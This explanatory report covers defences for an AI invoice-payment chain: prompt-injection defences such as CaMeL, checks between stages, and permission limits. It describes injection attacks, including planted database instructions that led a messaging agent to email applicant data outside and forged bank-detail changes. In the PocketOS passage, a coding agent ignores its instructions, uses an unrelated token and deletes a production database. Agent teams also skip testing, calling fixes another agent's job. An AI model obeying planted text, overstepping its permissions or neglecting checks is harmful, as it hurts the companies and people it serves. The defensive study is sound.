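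Some newer models resist these attacks well. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, planted hostile instructions in simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. With no special defence, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none of 949 runs with GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that the last figure does not show immunity, because their attacks did not adapt to the model. They cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model tested.

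### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early version of this problem, which occurred in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare let its compiler write to a system folder so that it could record usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

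Each program worked as designed. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, but no way to specify which one it was using, so it mixed them up.

In the payment chain, the bot is the deputy. It has the manufacturer's authority to pay, and the supplier has none. If the supplier's text determines which account the order pays, the bot uses the manufacturer's authority on the supplier's behalf. The accounting system accepts the payment because the bot's login is valid.

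Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and so could not have made it write to a file the user had no right to change. Similarly, a payment order could refer to an entry in a list of approved suppliers instead of containing an account number. The reasoning model could then still pick the wrong supplier, but it could not introduce a new account.

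David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because a developer can repair a program like Hardy's but can't remove a model's tendency to mix up data and instructions. He recommends giving a model only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text, a rule that came out of a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model reading a supplier's invoice could do only what the supplier could do. The US agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies have since published joint guidance on adopting AI agents. According to TechInformed, the agencies include a confused-deputy scenario and warn that agents with excessive privileges can make a single compromise more damaging.

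### What splitting the chain prevents

The split follows that rule at the retrieval stage. If a document contains a hostile instruction to open the accounting system, the retrieval agent can't carry it out, because it can only search.

However, the agent also passes text on. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger any consequential action. They apply this to the agent's output as well as its tools, because the output may manipulate another agent. A hostile line can survive in a summary, and the next model may trust the summary more than it would have trusted the original document.

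Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and they produced it in a system where one agent coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. Each agent had its own protection against prompt injection. The researchers planted an instruction in the database, then asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their tasks, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent sent Julie the summary and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

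The researchers also prove that whenever one agent can include tool output in its instructions to another, and some of that output is untrusted, protecting each agent separately does not protect the system.

The last handoff in the payment chain is much safer because the bot does not interpret text. Its script enters a payee, an amount and an account, and no wording in those fields can make it export the customer list. The reasoning model is the exposed stage because it reads the supplier's text and also fills in the order.

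### A plan made before reading

A system can protect that stage by deciding on its actions before any model reads outside text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this plan-then-execute. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, the assistant plans to read the calendar and then email the result to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, though it can change the contents of the email.

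This design suits invoices because nearly all of them need the same steps. Developers can write the plan once, and an orchestrator with no model in it can enforce the sequence.

Unlike the assistant, an invoice chain starts with an outsider's document. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt among the gaps in a leading defence of this kind. If a model writes the plan after reading the invoice, the supplier can influence that plan.

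### A reader without tools

Another approach, Willison's dual-LLM pattern, splits the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. For example, the quarantined model might extract the quantity from an invoice. Ordinary software stores that quantity under a label, and the privileged model uses only the label. The software substitutes the real value when it runs the tool.

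Designers can also restrict the reader's answers to forms that cannot carry an instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that must find this month's invoices in a set of files and email them to the accounting department. A separate model examines each file and answers only yes or no. Text in a hostile file can cause the model to count that file as an invoice, but it cannot make the system collect other files or send them elsewhere.

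The three-stage chain does not have this protection by default, because its reasoning model both reads and decides. To add it, a company could have one model copy the quantity, price and dates into a form, and let ordinary code calculate the payment. The form would keep out hostile sentences, but it would also leave out useful terms it had no field for. If the contract included a discount for late delivery, for example, the company would pay the full price.

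### CaMeL and the source of each value

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before seeing any outside data. A special interpreter then runs the program and calls a quarantined model whenever it has to process untrusted text.

The interpreter also records where each value came from. A value calculated from two others inherits the sources of both. Before each tool call, the interpreter can apply a policy, a rule about which sources may supply which inputs. For the payment order, a company might choose these rules:

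| Field | Permitted source |
|---|---|
| Payee | The list of approved suppliers |
| Account | The bank details in the supplier's record |
| Amount | The contract price and the warehouse's delivery record |

A different account number in the invoice would fail the second rule. The interpreter does not check whether the text looks suspicious, so rewording it would not help the attacker.

The third rule shows why such policies are hard to use in practice. If the system takes the quantity from the invoice, the invoice becomes a source of the amount, and the interpreter blocks every payment. The company therefore needs an independent record of the quantity or an exception to the rule.

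### Results and costs

CaMeL blocks nearly all the attacks in the standard tests. In the simulated tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues used, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of runs across five models without CaMeL, and in 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately. All the attacks that still succeeded involved boundary laundering. The researchers then gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data, and made the interpreter reject any instruction that depended on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against this version, which they call multi-CaMeL.

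CaMeL also makes agents complete fewer ordinary tasks. On 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest models. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports a larger reduction. None of 629 attacks succeeded against its adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters.

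Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so their figures cover only the drawbacks of planning in advance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured the added effect of the policies by running 16 simulated banking tasks three times each. CaMeL completed 32 to 34 of the 48 runs with its policies off, depending on the model, and 18 with them on. This is a serious problem for payments, because the policies are the part of CaMeL that protects the account number.

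Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the agent had fixed its plan before seeing the data. Sometimes the data showed that the task needed a step that the program did not contain. In other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or period, so it returned data for a similar one, and the program continued. A search that returns the superseded contract instead of the current one could cause the same failure. A fixed plan may therefore keep out hostile instructions but make the €12,000 payment more likely, unless it includes a check of the contract's dates.

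Garby and colleagues built an alternative, Randori, which keeps its checks on but lets the plan endorse particular values, accepting them in advance despite their source. Each endorsement appears in the program, where a reviewer can see it. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 runs. Across three models, it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The researchers also have machine-checked proofs that their interpreter tracks sources correctly. They found that CaMeL's interpreter can lose track of a value's source, for instance when an untrusted value causes the program to skip a step.

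They also point out that headline security scores mix easy and hard cases. In 97 of their 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack required an action the task's plan would never include, so planning in advance was usually enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already contained the actions the attacker needed. An attempt to redirect an invoice payment is like those 47, because the plan always includes a payment.

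Planning in advance can also fail if the plan is too open. One of the banking tasks was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. CaMeL, running without policies, wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, and two attacks succeeded. The company's plan should therefore specify what to extract from an invoice and never tell a model to do whatever the document requires.

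### When the action layer reads the screen

A computer-use agent reads the screen to decide where to click, so a hostile message there can reach the action layer without passing through the earlier stages. A scripted bot is less exposed because it ignores any text on the screen that its script does not use.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the same defence to such agents. A planning model that never sees the screen writes a program with branches for the situations it expects, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A second model reports what is on the screen, and the program follows the matching branch. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for tasks where agents used direct software connections.

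The researchers report that the protected system keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts per task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected system completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five. Repeated attempts are unsuitable for payments because a failed attempt may already have changed something.

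The plan stops hostile text from adding actions, but a false reading of the screen can still make the program take the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, an agent might click on an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice and end up on an attacker's website. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm the reading, but some attacks got past each check. Source policies are also hard to apply because the same click could open a menu or release a payment. This is another reason to use a script for payments, besides its being more reliable on stable screens.

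### A false value in a permitted field

An attacker may not need to give the model any instructions. If the chain takes the account number from the invoice, a fraudster can send an invoice that looks genuine but has a different number. The plan runs as intended, the quarantined model copies the number correctly, and the bot pays the fraudster. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed plan protects the choice and order of the actions, but that untrusted data can still influence details such as the recipient of an email.

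Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The task was to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Without endorsement, the system blocked the attack, but it could not have made a genuine payment from the file either. Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of any method that tracks only where values come from. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and excluded it from the threats their system was meant to stop.

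Taking the account number from the supplier's record prevents an invoice from redirecting the payment, but an attacker can then try to change the record. Suppliers do change banks, and the manufacturer usually learns of a change from a letter or an email. If a model reads a forged message and updates the record, every later payment to that supplier will pass the policy check with the false account number. A company can prevent this by blocking automatic updates until someone has confirmed the change with the supplier, using contact details that were on file before the message arrived.

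Source tracking does not catch the superseded contract. The €12 price comes from a genuine document in the manufacturer's store, which the policy permits as a source, so CaMeL would allow the €12,000 payment.

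## Checks at the handoffs between stages

A check is an automatic test at a handoff between stages. It can establish whether the contract behind a price is still in force, which tracking the price's source does not do. The check can pass the material on, correct it, block it or escalate it to a person. In the payment chain, a check can go between the retrieval agent and the reasoning model, and another between the reasoning model and the bot.

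### What the stages have to pass on

A check can only test the information it receives. If the retrieval agent passes on only a sentence saying the agreed price is €12, the checking software has no contract number to look up and no date to compare. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, therefore recommends structured handoffs, in which each stage fills in a fixed set of fields.

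One example is a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. If the chatbot forwards the request as plain text, the booking agent treats the traveller as an executive based at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot fills in a form instead, the empty fields for airport and cabin class show what is missing, so the booking agent stops and asks.

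For the invoice, the retrieval agent should send each passage with its contract number, version, and start and end dates. The order should include the payee, amount and account, along with the invoice number, contract number, quantity and unit price. The check needs those last four fields even if the bot doesn't. Xie and colleagues found a similar benefit from a layer that traced each claim from agent to agent and stepped in when necessary. It kept planted errors from taking hold in at least 89% of runs.

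AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP01 Design modular, fault-tolerant agentic reasoning components* also recommends giving each stage fixed input and output fields, switching to a simpler search when the main one fails, and logging which search was used. For payments, that fallback could be worse than an outage, because it might return the old contract and let through an invoice that an outage would have stopped. If the handoff includes the search method, a check can hold any result that came from the fallback.

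### After retrieval

Four tests suit this handoff.

| Test | What it needs | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Source: does the price come from a signed contract or amendment? | The document's type and its number in the contract register | Discard the passage and search again |
| Version: has another document replaced this one? | A link from each contract to its replacement | Fetch the replacement and drop the old version |
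| Date: was the contract in force on the date that determines the price? | Start and end dates, and the order or delivery date | Fetch the version that was in force, or hold the invoice |
| Agreement: do all current records give the same price? | Every active price for the part in the register | Hold the invoice for a person |

The source test keeps the supplier's invoice from counting as evidence of the agreed price. It should also require more than a file's existence as evidence. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. Another model created an empty file with the list's name, and agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list.

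The superseded contract passes the source test because it is genuine. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes the same problem in agents' stored memories, where a policy that the organisation itself has revoked still passes every test of provenance, and argues for testing validity when a memory is read. Testing the €12 contract only when it entered the index would not help, because it was valid then.

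For the version test, *Controlling Authority Retrieval* sets a minimum standard that any search returning a superseded document must also return a replacement. A payment chain should also remove the old document, because models often use the obsolete value when both documents are in the prompt.

*TimelyRAG* (2026) offers a graded version of the date test. It ranks documents with a penalty that is zero within the period when their clauses apply and grows with distance from that period. A payment check needs a yes or no, because a contract that expired yesterday is as invalid as one that expired last year. Yadav's system already stores the dates needed for this check.

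Ordinary code should compare the dates, because models can confuse them. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) gave a model two conflicting versions of a text and kept their revision dates fixed. Changing the collection date, a separate field, redirected the model's answers.

When current records disagree, *NuggetIndex* (2026) marks the fact as disputed so that a model can mention the dispute in its answer. A payment order has no room for such a remark, so the check should hold the invoice. The check should also query the register, not just compare the retrieved passages, because if the search misses the new contract, the passages will contain only one price and the conflict won't show.

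Querying the register also catches cases where a clerk files the new contract but forgets to end the old one, because the register then lists two active prices. But if nobody registers the new contract, the old one passes all four tests.

### Before the bot acts

The check before payment has a short, structured order to work with, and no money has moved yet.

| Test | What it needs | What happens on failure |
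|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: does the amount equal quantity times unit price, plus any tax? | The quantity, price and tax rate | Return the order to the reasoning model once, then hold it |
| Records: do the price, quantity and account match the company's own data? | The contract register, delivery record and supplier record | Block the order and report the difference |
| Business rules: is the invoice unpaid, within the limit and under a current contract? | The ledger and the written rules | Block the order or send it to a person |

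The arithmetic test alone passes the €12,000 order, because 1,000 × €12 is €12,000. The records test catches the error by looking up the price in the contract register, the company's authoritative database for prices (its "system of record"). The price there is €10, so the total should be €10,000. Accounts departments already do a similar check, called a three-way match, when they compare an invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record.

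*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured the value of such tests in a simulated airline's customer service. The airline's software carried out any well-formed request, even one that company policy prohibited, such as cancelling a non-refundable booking. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database wrong without producing an error message. The researchers then added four fixed checks that read the database before each change and could block the change.

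The rules raised the share of successful tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs produced almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test. In one task, the customer gave false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the rules handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so at most once in 16. Similarly, a supplier's claim that the price is €12 cannot change what the register contains.

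Adding rules did not raise the success rate in a simulated shop whose software already enforced its own policies. The rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance, and the researchers attributed most of the drop to a coding mistake in a rule. A company should therefore check what its accounting system already rejects, such as a repeated invoice number, before writing a rule to do the same thing.

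When a rule crashed, Reddy's software let the change go ahead. That avoids needless blocks in an experiment, but a payment system should hold the order until the check works.

The bot can also check that it is about to pay the right invoice. Althoubi (2026), *Look Before You Leap*, tested ways of telling software where to edit a file. When the text had shifted by one line, instructions that used line numbers corrupted 99.1% of the files without reporting an error. Instructions that quoted the exact text to replace either worked or failed visibly. Telling a bot to pay the third invoice in a list has the same weakness as using line numbers. If the bot must find the invoice number and amount on the screen before it submits the payment, it will stop when the list changes.

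### What the Snowball experiment found

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) compared early and late checks in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer looked for inconsistencies without access to the filings. The study used 140 questions about real filings.

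The researcher's output was seeded with 346 errors, which shifted amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. One error changed a company's costs from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst used the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the writer attributed the increase to supply-chain problems.

To find the errors after each stage, GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without knowing the correct figures, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values.

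| Output examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the number-matching program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Both methods lost most ground when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. By the end, neither method found 23.7% of the errors.

Singh and Pawar next ran three versions of the chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no check, one ran the number-matching program only at the end, and one ran it at each of the three handoffs, as what they call a gate. Each gate marked wrong values and gave the next agent an instruction to use the corrected ones.

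| Result | No check | Check at the end | Three gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors respectively. Together they flagged 76.9%, barely more than the gate after the researcher did on its own. Only one of their 266 interventions was a false alarm. In 87 interventions, though, the wrong figure disappeared and the next agent failed to use the right one, which left a gap in the report. Such gaps explain most of the lower consistency score. The scoring model did not have the correct figures, so it could rate a fluent report with a wrong number above an accurate report with a gap.

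### How far the result applies to payments

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, and that the gate after the researcher should get the most resources. They have good evidence for early checks but only weak evidence against late ones.

The check at the end could detect errors but not correct or block them, so errors were almost certain to survive at a rate close to that of the unchecked chain. A check placed before a bot can stop the order. In the detection experiment, the number-matching program still found 67.1% of the errors in the final text, and a check that could block them could have stopped them there.

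The 10.7% figure also understates the last gate's performance. It is a share of all 346 errors, but only 24.6% of them were still in the writer's text after the earlier gates had acted. If every flag concerned one of these remaining errors, the last gate found about 43% of them.

The decline should be smaller for payments, because an order keeps the amount in its own field, where it is harder to miss than in prose. The order mainly loses the contract behind the amount, which the extra fields restore. Singh and Pawar name structured handoffs as a possible alternative to gates but did not test them.

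The benchmark supplied the gates with the correct figures, which many companies would not have. Without them, even the best of the five models tested found only 87.0% of the errors in the researcher's output. These models are no longer current, but skill is only part of the difficulty, because a model without reference values has to judge whether a number is plausible. If a part used to cost €12, that price still looks plausible after it has changed. The four models with separate results for each type of figure found 71–98% of the altered percentages but only 49–86% of the altered dollar amounts.

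The gates also accepted any number within 2% of the reference value. A price cut from €12.00 to €11.80 would pass, at a cost of €200 on 1,000 units. A payment check should therefore compare prices to the cent.

### Fixed rules and model reviewers

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and its errors are easy to trace. Althoubi tested rules on 9,930 computer commands. Two exact tests, one for correct syntax and one for whether the named program existed, caught half of the invalid commands and blocked no valid ones. Adding a test of each command's options raised the catch rate to 95.8% but also blocked 10.0% of the valid commands, because the list of permitted options was incomplete. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking commands that fail an exact test and only raising a warning for those that fail a less certain one.

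For payments, a fixed rule could block an order with a mismatched account number and send one with an unusually large amount to a person. But fixed rules need structured data, and they cannot easily judge whether an email amounts to a price change or how a discount clause applies to a late delivery. A model reviewer can at least attempt those judgments.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) compared reviewers on 100 difficult mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of them alone. When it reviewed its own solutions, it rejected most of the wrong ones but also many correct ones. A reviewer from a different model family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected solutions more selectively.

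| Check | Errors caught | Correct items wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules (Althoubi) | 50% | 0% |
| All rules (Althoubi) | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| Review by the same model (Tanveer) | 85% | 35% |
| Review by a different model (Tanveer) | 56% | 2% |

After one round of revision, review by a different model raised the number of correct answers from 52 to 64. Self-review raised it to 58, a gain that could be due to chance. A third reviewer, too weak to solve the problems itself, changed no answers but doubled the cost. About 16% of the different model's reviews were unreadable, and Tanveer counted those as approvals. A payment system should treat an unreadable review as a reason to hold the order.

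Checking with a different model may help because it makes different mistakes. But Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models which found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review each by Claude and GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

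A model reviewer in insurance underwriting did better. According to *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026), it caught 87% of the problems in 500 cases, and about one in eight of its flags was wrong. But it flagged 45% of the cases. At that rate, 4,500 of 10,000 invoices would need checking.

A correct warning helps only if it changes what the next stage does. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, 2026) compared a chain that had a dedicated reviewer with an open discussion among models. The reviewer's warnings were right more often than those in the discussion (0.861 compared with 0.644), but they were much less likely to change the next answer, and the discussion produced better results. A check before a bot should therefore control whether the order goes ahead, not just attach a comment to it.

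After a check blocks an action, the agent may still fail to find the right one. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a model checked agents' actions in simulated airline and shop tasks. It intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but after a block the agents completed at most 21% of tasks, and in some settings almost none. Checking also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. The study used two small models, and its software accepted the last proposal after three rejections in a row. A payment system should instead hold the invoice after repeated rejections.

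A model reviewer would also need access to the register to detect the price cut. Once the register is available, a fixed rule can compare the two prices more reliably and with less computation.

### Checks that every stage leaves to another

Dividing work among agents can reduce checking. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed on 12 tasks that teams of agents can behave less ethically than a single agent (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why and found that agents in teams checked less (*Aligning AI Teams*).

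In the main experiment, either one Claude agent or a team of nine built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that the software should catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but no solution could do both, so they had to choose. The teams' software usually caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

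Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix it once they knew. Some said the problem was another agent's job or did not need fixing. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. The differences in testing, discovery and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though such an analysis cannot prove that they caused it. In a second task, building a news recommender, the link was much weaker.

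Reviews by fellow agents, dedicated reviewers and the manager did not work reliably, even though the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only in some cases, and telling every agent that it was responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

Appointing a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it, worked better. Combining the lead with a written safety specification that the manager shared with the team worked best. On average, the combination increased the share of sepsis cases the system caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for the lead alone and 15 for the specification alone. It was also more consistent across models than either measure alone. The study used only Claude models, and none of its tasks involved payments.

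The invoice chain has a similar gap. The retrieval agent is told to find a contract and the reasoning model is told to apply it, so both can follow their instructions without either checking that the contract is in force. The company can close the gap with a written rule, such as "pay only if the contract was in force on the delivery date", and one check that can block any order that breaks the rule. A named employee should be responsible for keeping that check correct.

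### The arithmetic with checks

Without checks, the illustrative chain makes 465 wrong payments in 10,000. Suppose a check after retrieval catches 75% of the retrieval errors, and those prices are then corrected. Of the 300 wrong prices, 75 get through, and the reasoning model uses 90% of those, or 67.5. It makes its own errors in 2% of the remaining cases, or 198.7, which brings the total to about 266 wrong payments.

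Now suppose a check before payment catches half of all the wrong orders it receives.

| Checks in place | Wrong payments in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 465 |
| After retrieval only | 266 |
| Before payment only | 232 |
| Both | 133 |

With these numbers, the late check prevents slightly more wrong payments than the early one. It catches a smaller share of the errors within its scope, but that scope includes the reasoning model's mistakes as well as the search's. However, the early check can often fix the problem by fetching another document, while the late one usually has to hold the invoice.

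The figure of 133 also depends on the late check catching errors that the early one missed. In the Snowball experiment, extra gates with the same reference values added only 1.5 percentage points to the share of errors flagged. If both payment checks rely on a register that lacks the new contract, neither will catch the old price. The late check would then have to catch two thirds of the reasoning model's own errors to halve the total. It would be more likely to catch the old price if it used a purchase order that the buyer had entered separately, provided the buyer used the new price.

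Neither check covers execution faults, which happen after the order has passed.

### The cost of false alarms

Wrong orders are rare, so a check with even a modest false-alarm rate stops more correct orders than wrong ones. After the retrieval check, about 9,734 of the 10,000 orders are correct. The table shows the results if the check before payment stops 133 wrong orders but also some correct ones.

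| Share of correct orders held | Correct orders held | Share of held orders that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 195 | 41% |
| 10% | 973 | 12% |
| 35% | 3,407 | 4% |

These are the false-alarm rates of Tanveer's different-model reviewer, Althoubi's full set of rules and Tanveer's self-review. The rates for invoices could be quite different.

In money terms, a check is worth having if

wrong orders stopped × average loss > correct orders held × cost of clearing each one.

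If a wrong order costs €2,000 and clearing a false alarm costs €20, the check saves €266,000. Even at a 35% false-alarm rate, clearing the false alarms costs only about €68,000. But the saving depends on the person who clears them still recognising the real errors. At that rate, they would see about 26 false alarms for every wrong order, and people who approve nearly everything they see may stop looking closely. Holding invoices can also lead to late fees or strain relations with suppliers.

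An average can hide one bad rule among several good ones. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejection with the correct way to complete the task. Their rule on cancellations was right all 161 times it rejected a change, but their rule on baggage was wrong 40 times out of 42. A company can test each new rule on past invoices and count how many correct payments it would have stopped. It should repeat the count after changing the reasoning model, because the same rules lowered success on three tasks in the GPT-5.2 test.

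## Permission limits for each stage

A permission limit restricts what a stage may read or do, whether or not its reasoning is sound, and software outside the model enforces it. A check at a handoff tests whether an order is right, but a limit doesn't depend on spotting a particular mistake, so it also contains errors and attacks that nobody foresaw.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. This reduces the damage from accidents and errors as well as attacks. They distinguish permission to read from permission to write, and call the holder of a permission a principal, the "unit of accountability in a computer system".

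The retrieval agent needs only read access. When an employee requests a search, the agent should open only documents that the employee could open. Otherwise a clerk could use it to look up the directors' salaries. An invoice that arrives by email has no requesting user, so the company has to choose whose permissions apply. An accounts clerk's permissions would do, limited to records for the supplier on the invoice.

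Permission to read a document is also different from permission to base a decision on it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) uses the term activation authority for permission for stored information to influence a later action. An auditor may need to read the superseded contract, but that contract should not affect the price of goods delivered after its replacement took effect. The company can enforce this by building the date filter into the payment process's read permissions.

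The reasoning model takes in text and returns an order, so it needs no credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that a system accepts as proof of identity). If it does have to query a system, other software can supply the credential without showing it to the model, so a hostile document can't trick the model into revealing it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each request against a policy and can insert the credential on the server after allowing the request.

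The bot should have a short list of typed actions, each with a fixed name and fields, such as "pay invoice" with an invoice number, a supplier number and an amount. Software can judge such an action from its fields, but can't reliably predict what an arbitrary command will do. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system of machine-checked rules for agents, blocks tools whose effects it cannot model, such as general shell commands. They made up 13% of the calls it stopped in one benchmark.

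### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

Each stage should log in under its own identity. If all three share an account, that account needs every permission that any of them needs, and the log won't show which stage acted. Separate identities also let the company shut off one stage without stopping the others.

A credential should expire soon after the task it was for. When the bot takes a job, the orchestrator could request a credential that is valid for five minutes and allows one payment to one supplier. A thief who found it the next day could not use it. If a retry had to reuse the same credential, the accounting system could also recognise and reject a duplicate payment.

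Long-lived credentials attract attackers. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an October attack on Railway, which hosts other companies' software. The attackers obtained and decrypted customer variables from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Developers often keep passwords and keys in such variables, and any that had expired would have been useless to the attackers.

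### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a Railway customer that makes software for car rental companies. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident soon afterwards in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a system's data. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent one delete command. That command erased the production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds. Aquino interviewed Crane and reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (2026) that the volume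 had the same name in staging and production.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could delete data. The agent's instructions also told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but Crane wrote that system prompts are "advisory" and do not enforce limits.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* page lists tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace or one environment of a project.

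Both may be partly right. Those scopes limit where a token works, while Crane also wanted limits on what it could do. A token restricted to staging would probably have prevented the deletion, but one restricted to production to manage its domains might not have. Railway recovered the data, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that customers could now reverse such deletions within 48 hours.

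The PocketOS incident involved a single agent and no attacker, but it shows that an agent's real permissions include every credential it can find, whatever the owner meant it for. In a three-stage chain, if someone saves the payment bot's password in a folder that the retrieval agent indexes, the password can end up in a prompt.

Companies can block agents' access to stored credentials. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes nono, a tool that uses the operating system to block sensitive file paths and keep credentials out of an agent's memory. Its makers designed it for work on a developer's own machine, not for remote agents that run for long periods. Railway offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too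 strong.

### Caps and approved payees

A cap on each payment is easy to enforce because software only has to compare two numbers. With a cap of €15,000, the software would block a €12,000 payment that a misplaced decimal point had turned into €120,000.

A daily cap on total payments limits the damage from repeated errors. Without one, a bot that paid 50 invoices at the old price would overpay by €100,000. With a daily limit of €100,000 per supplier, it would pay eight invoices of €12,000 each and overpay by €16,000 before it had to stop. The limit would also delay correct payments, since 50 invoices of €10,000 would take five days to pay. If nobody investigates why the bot reached its limit, it will continue overpaying the next day.

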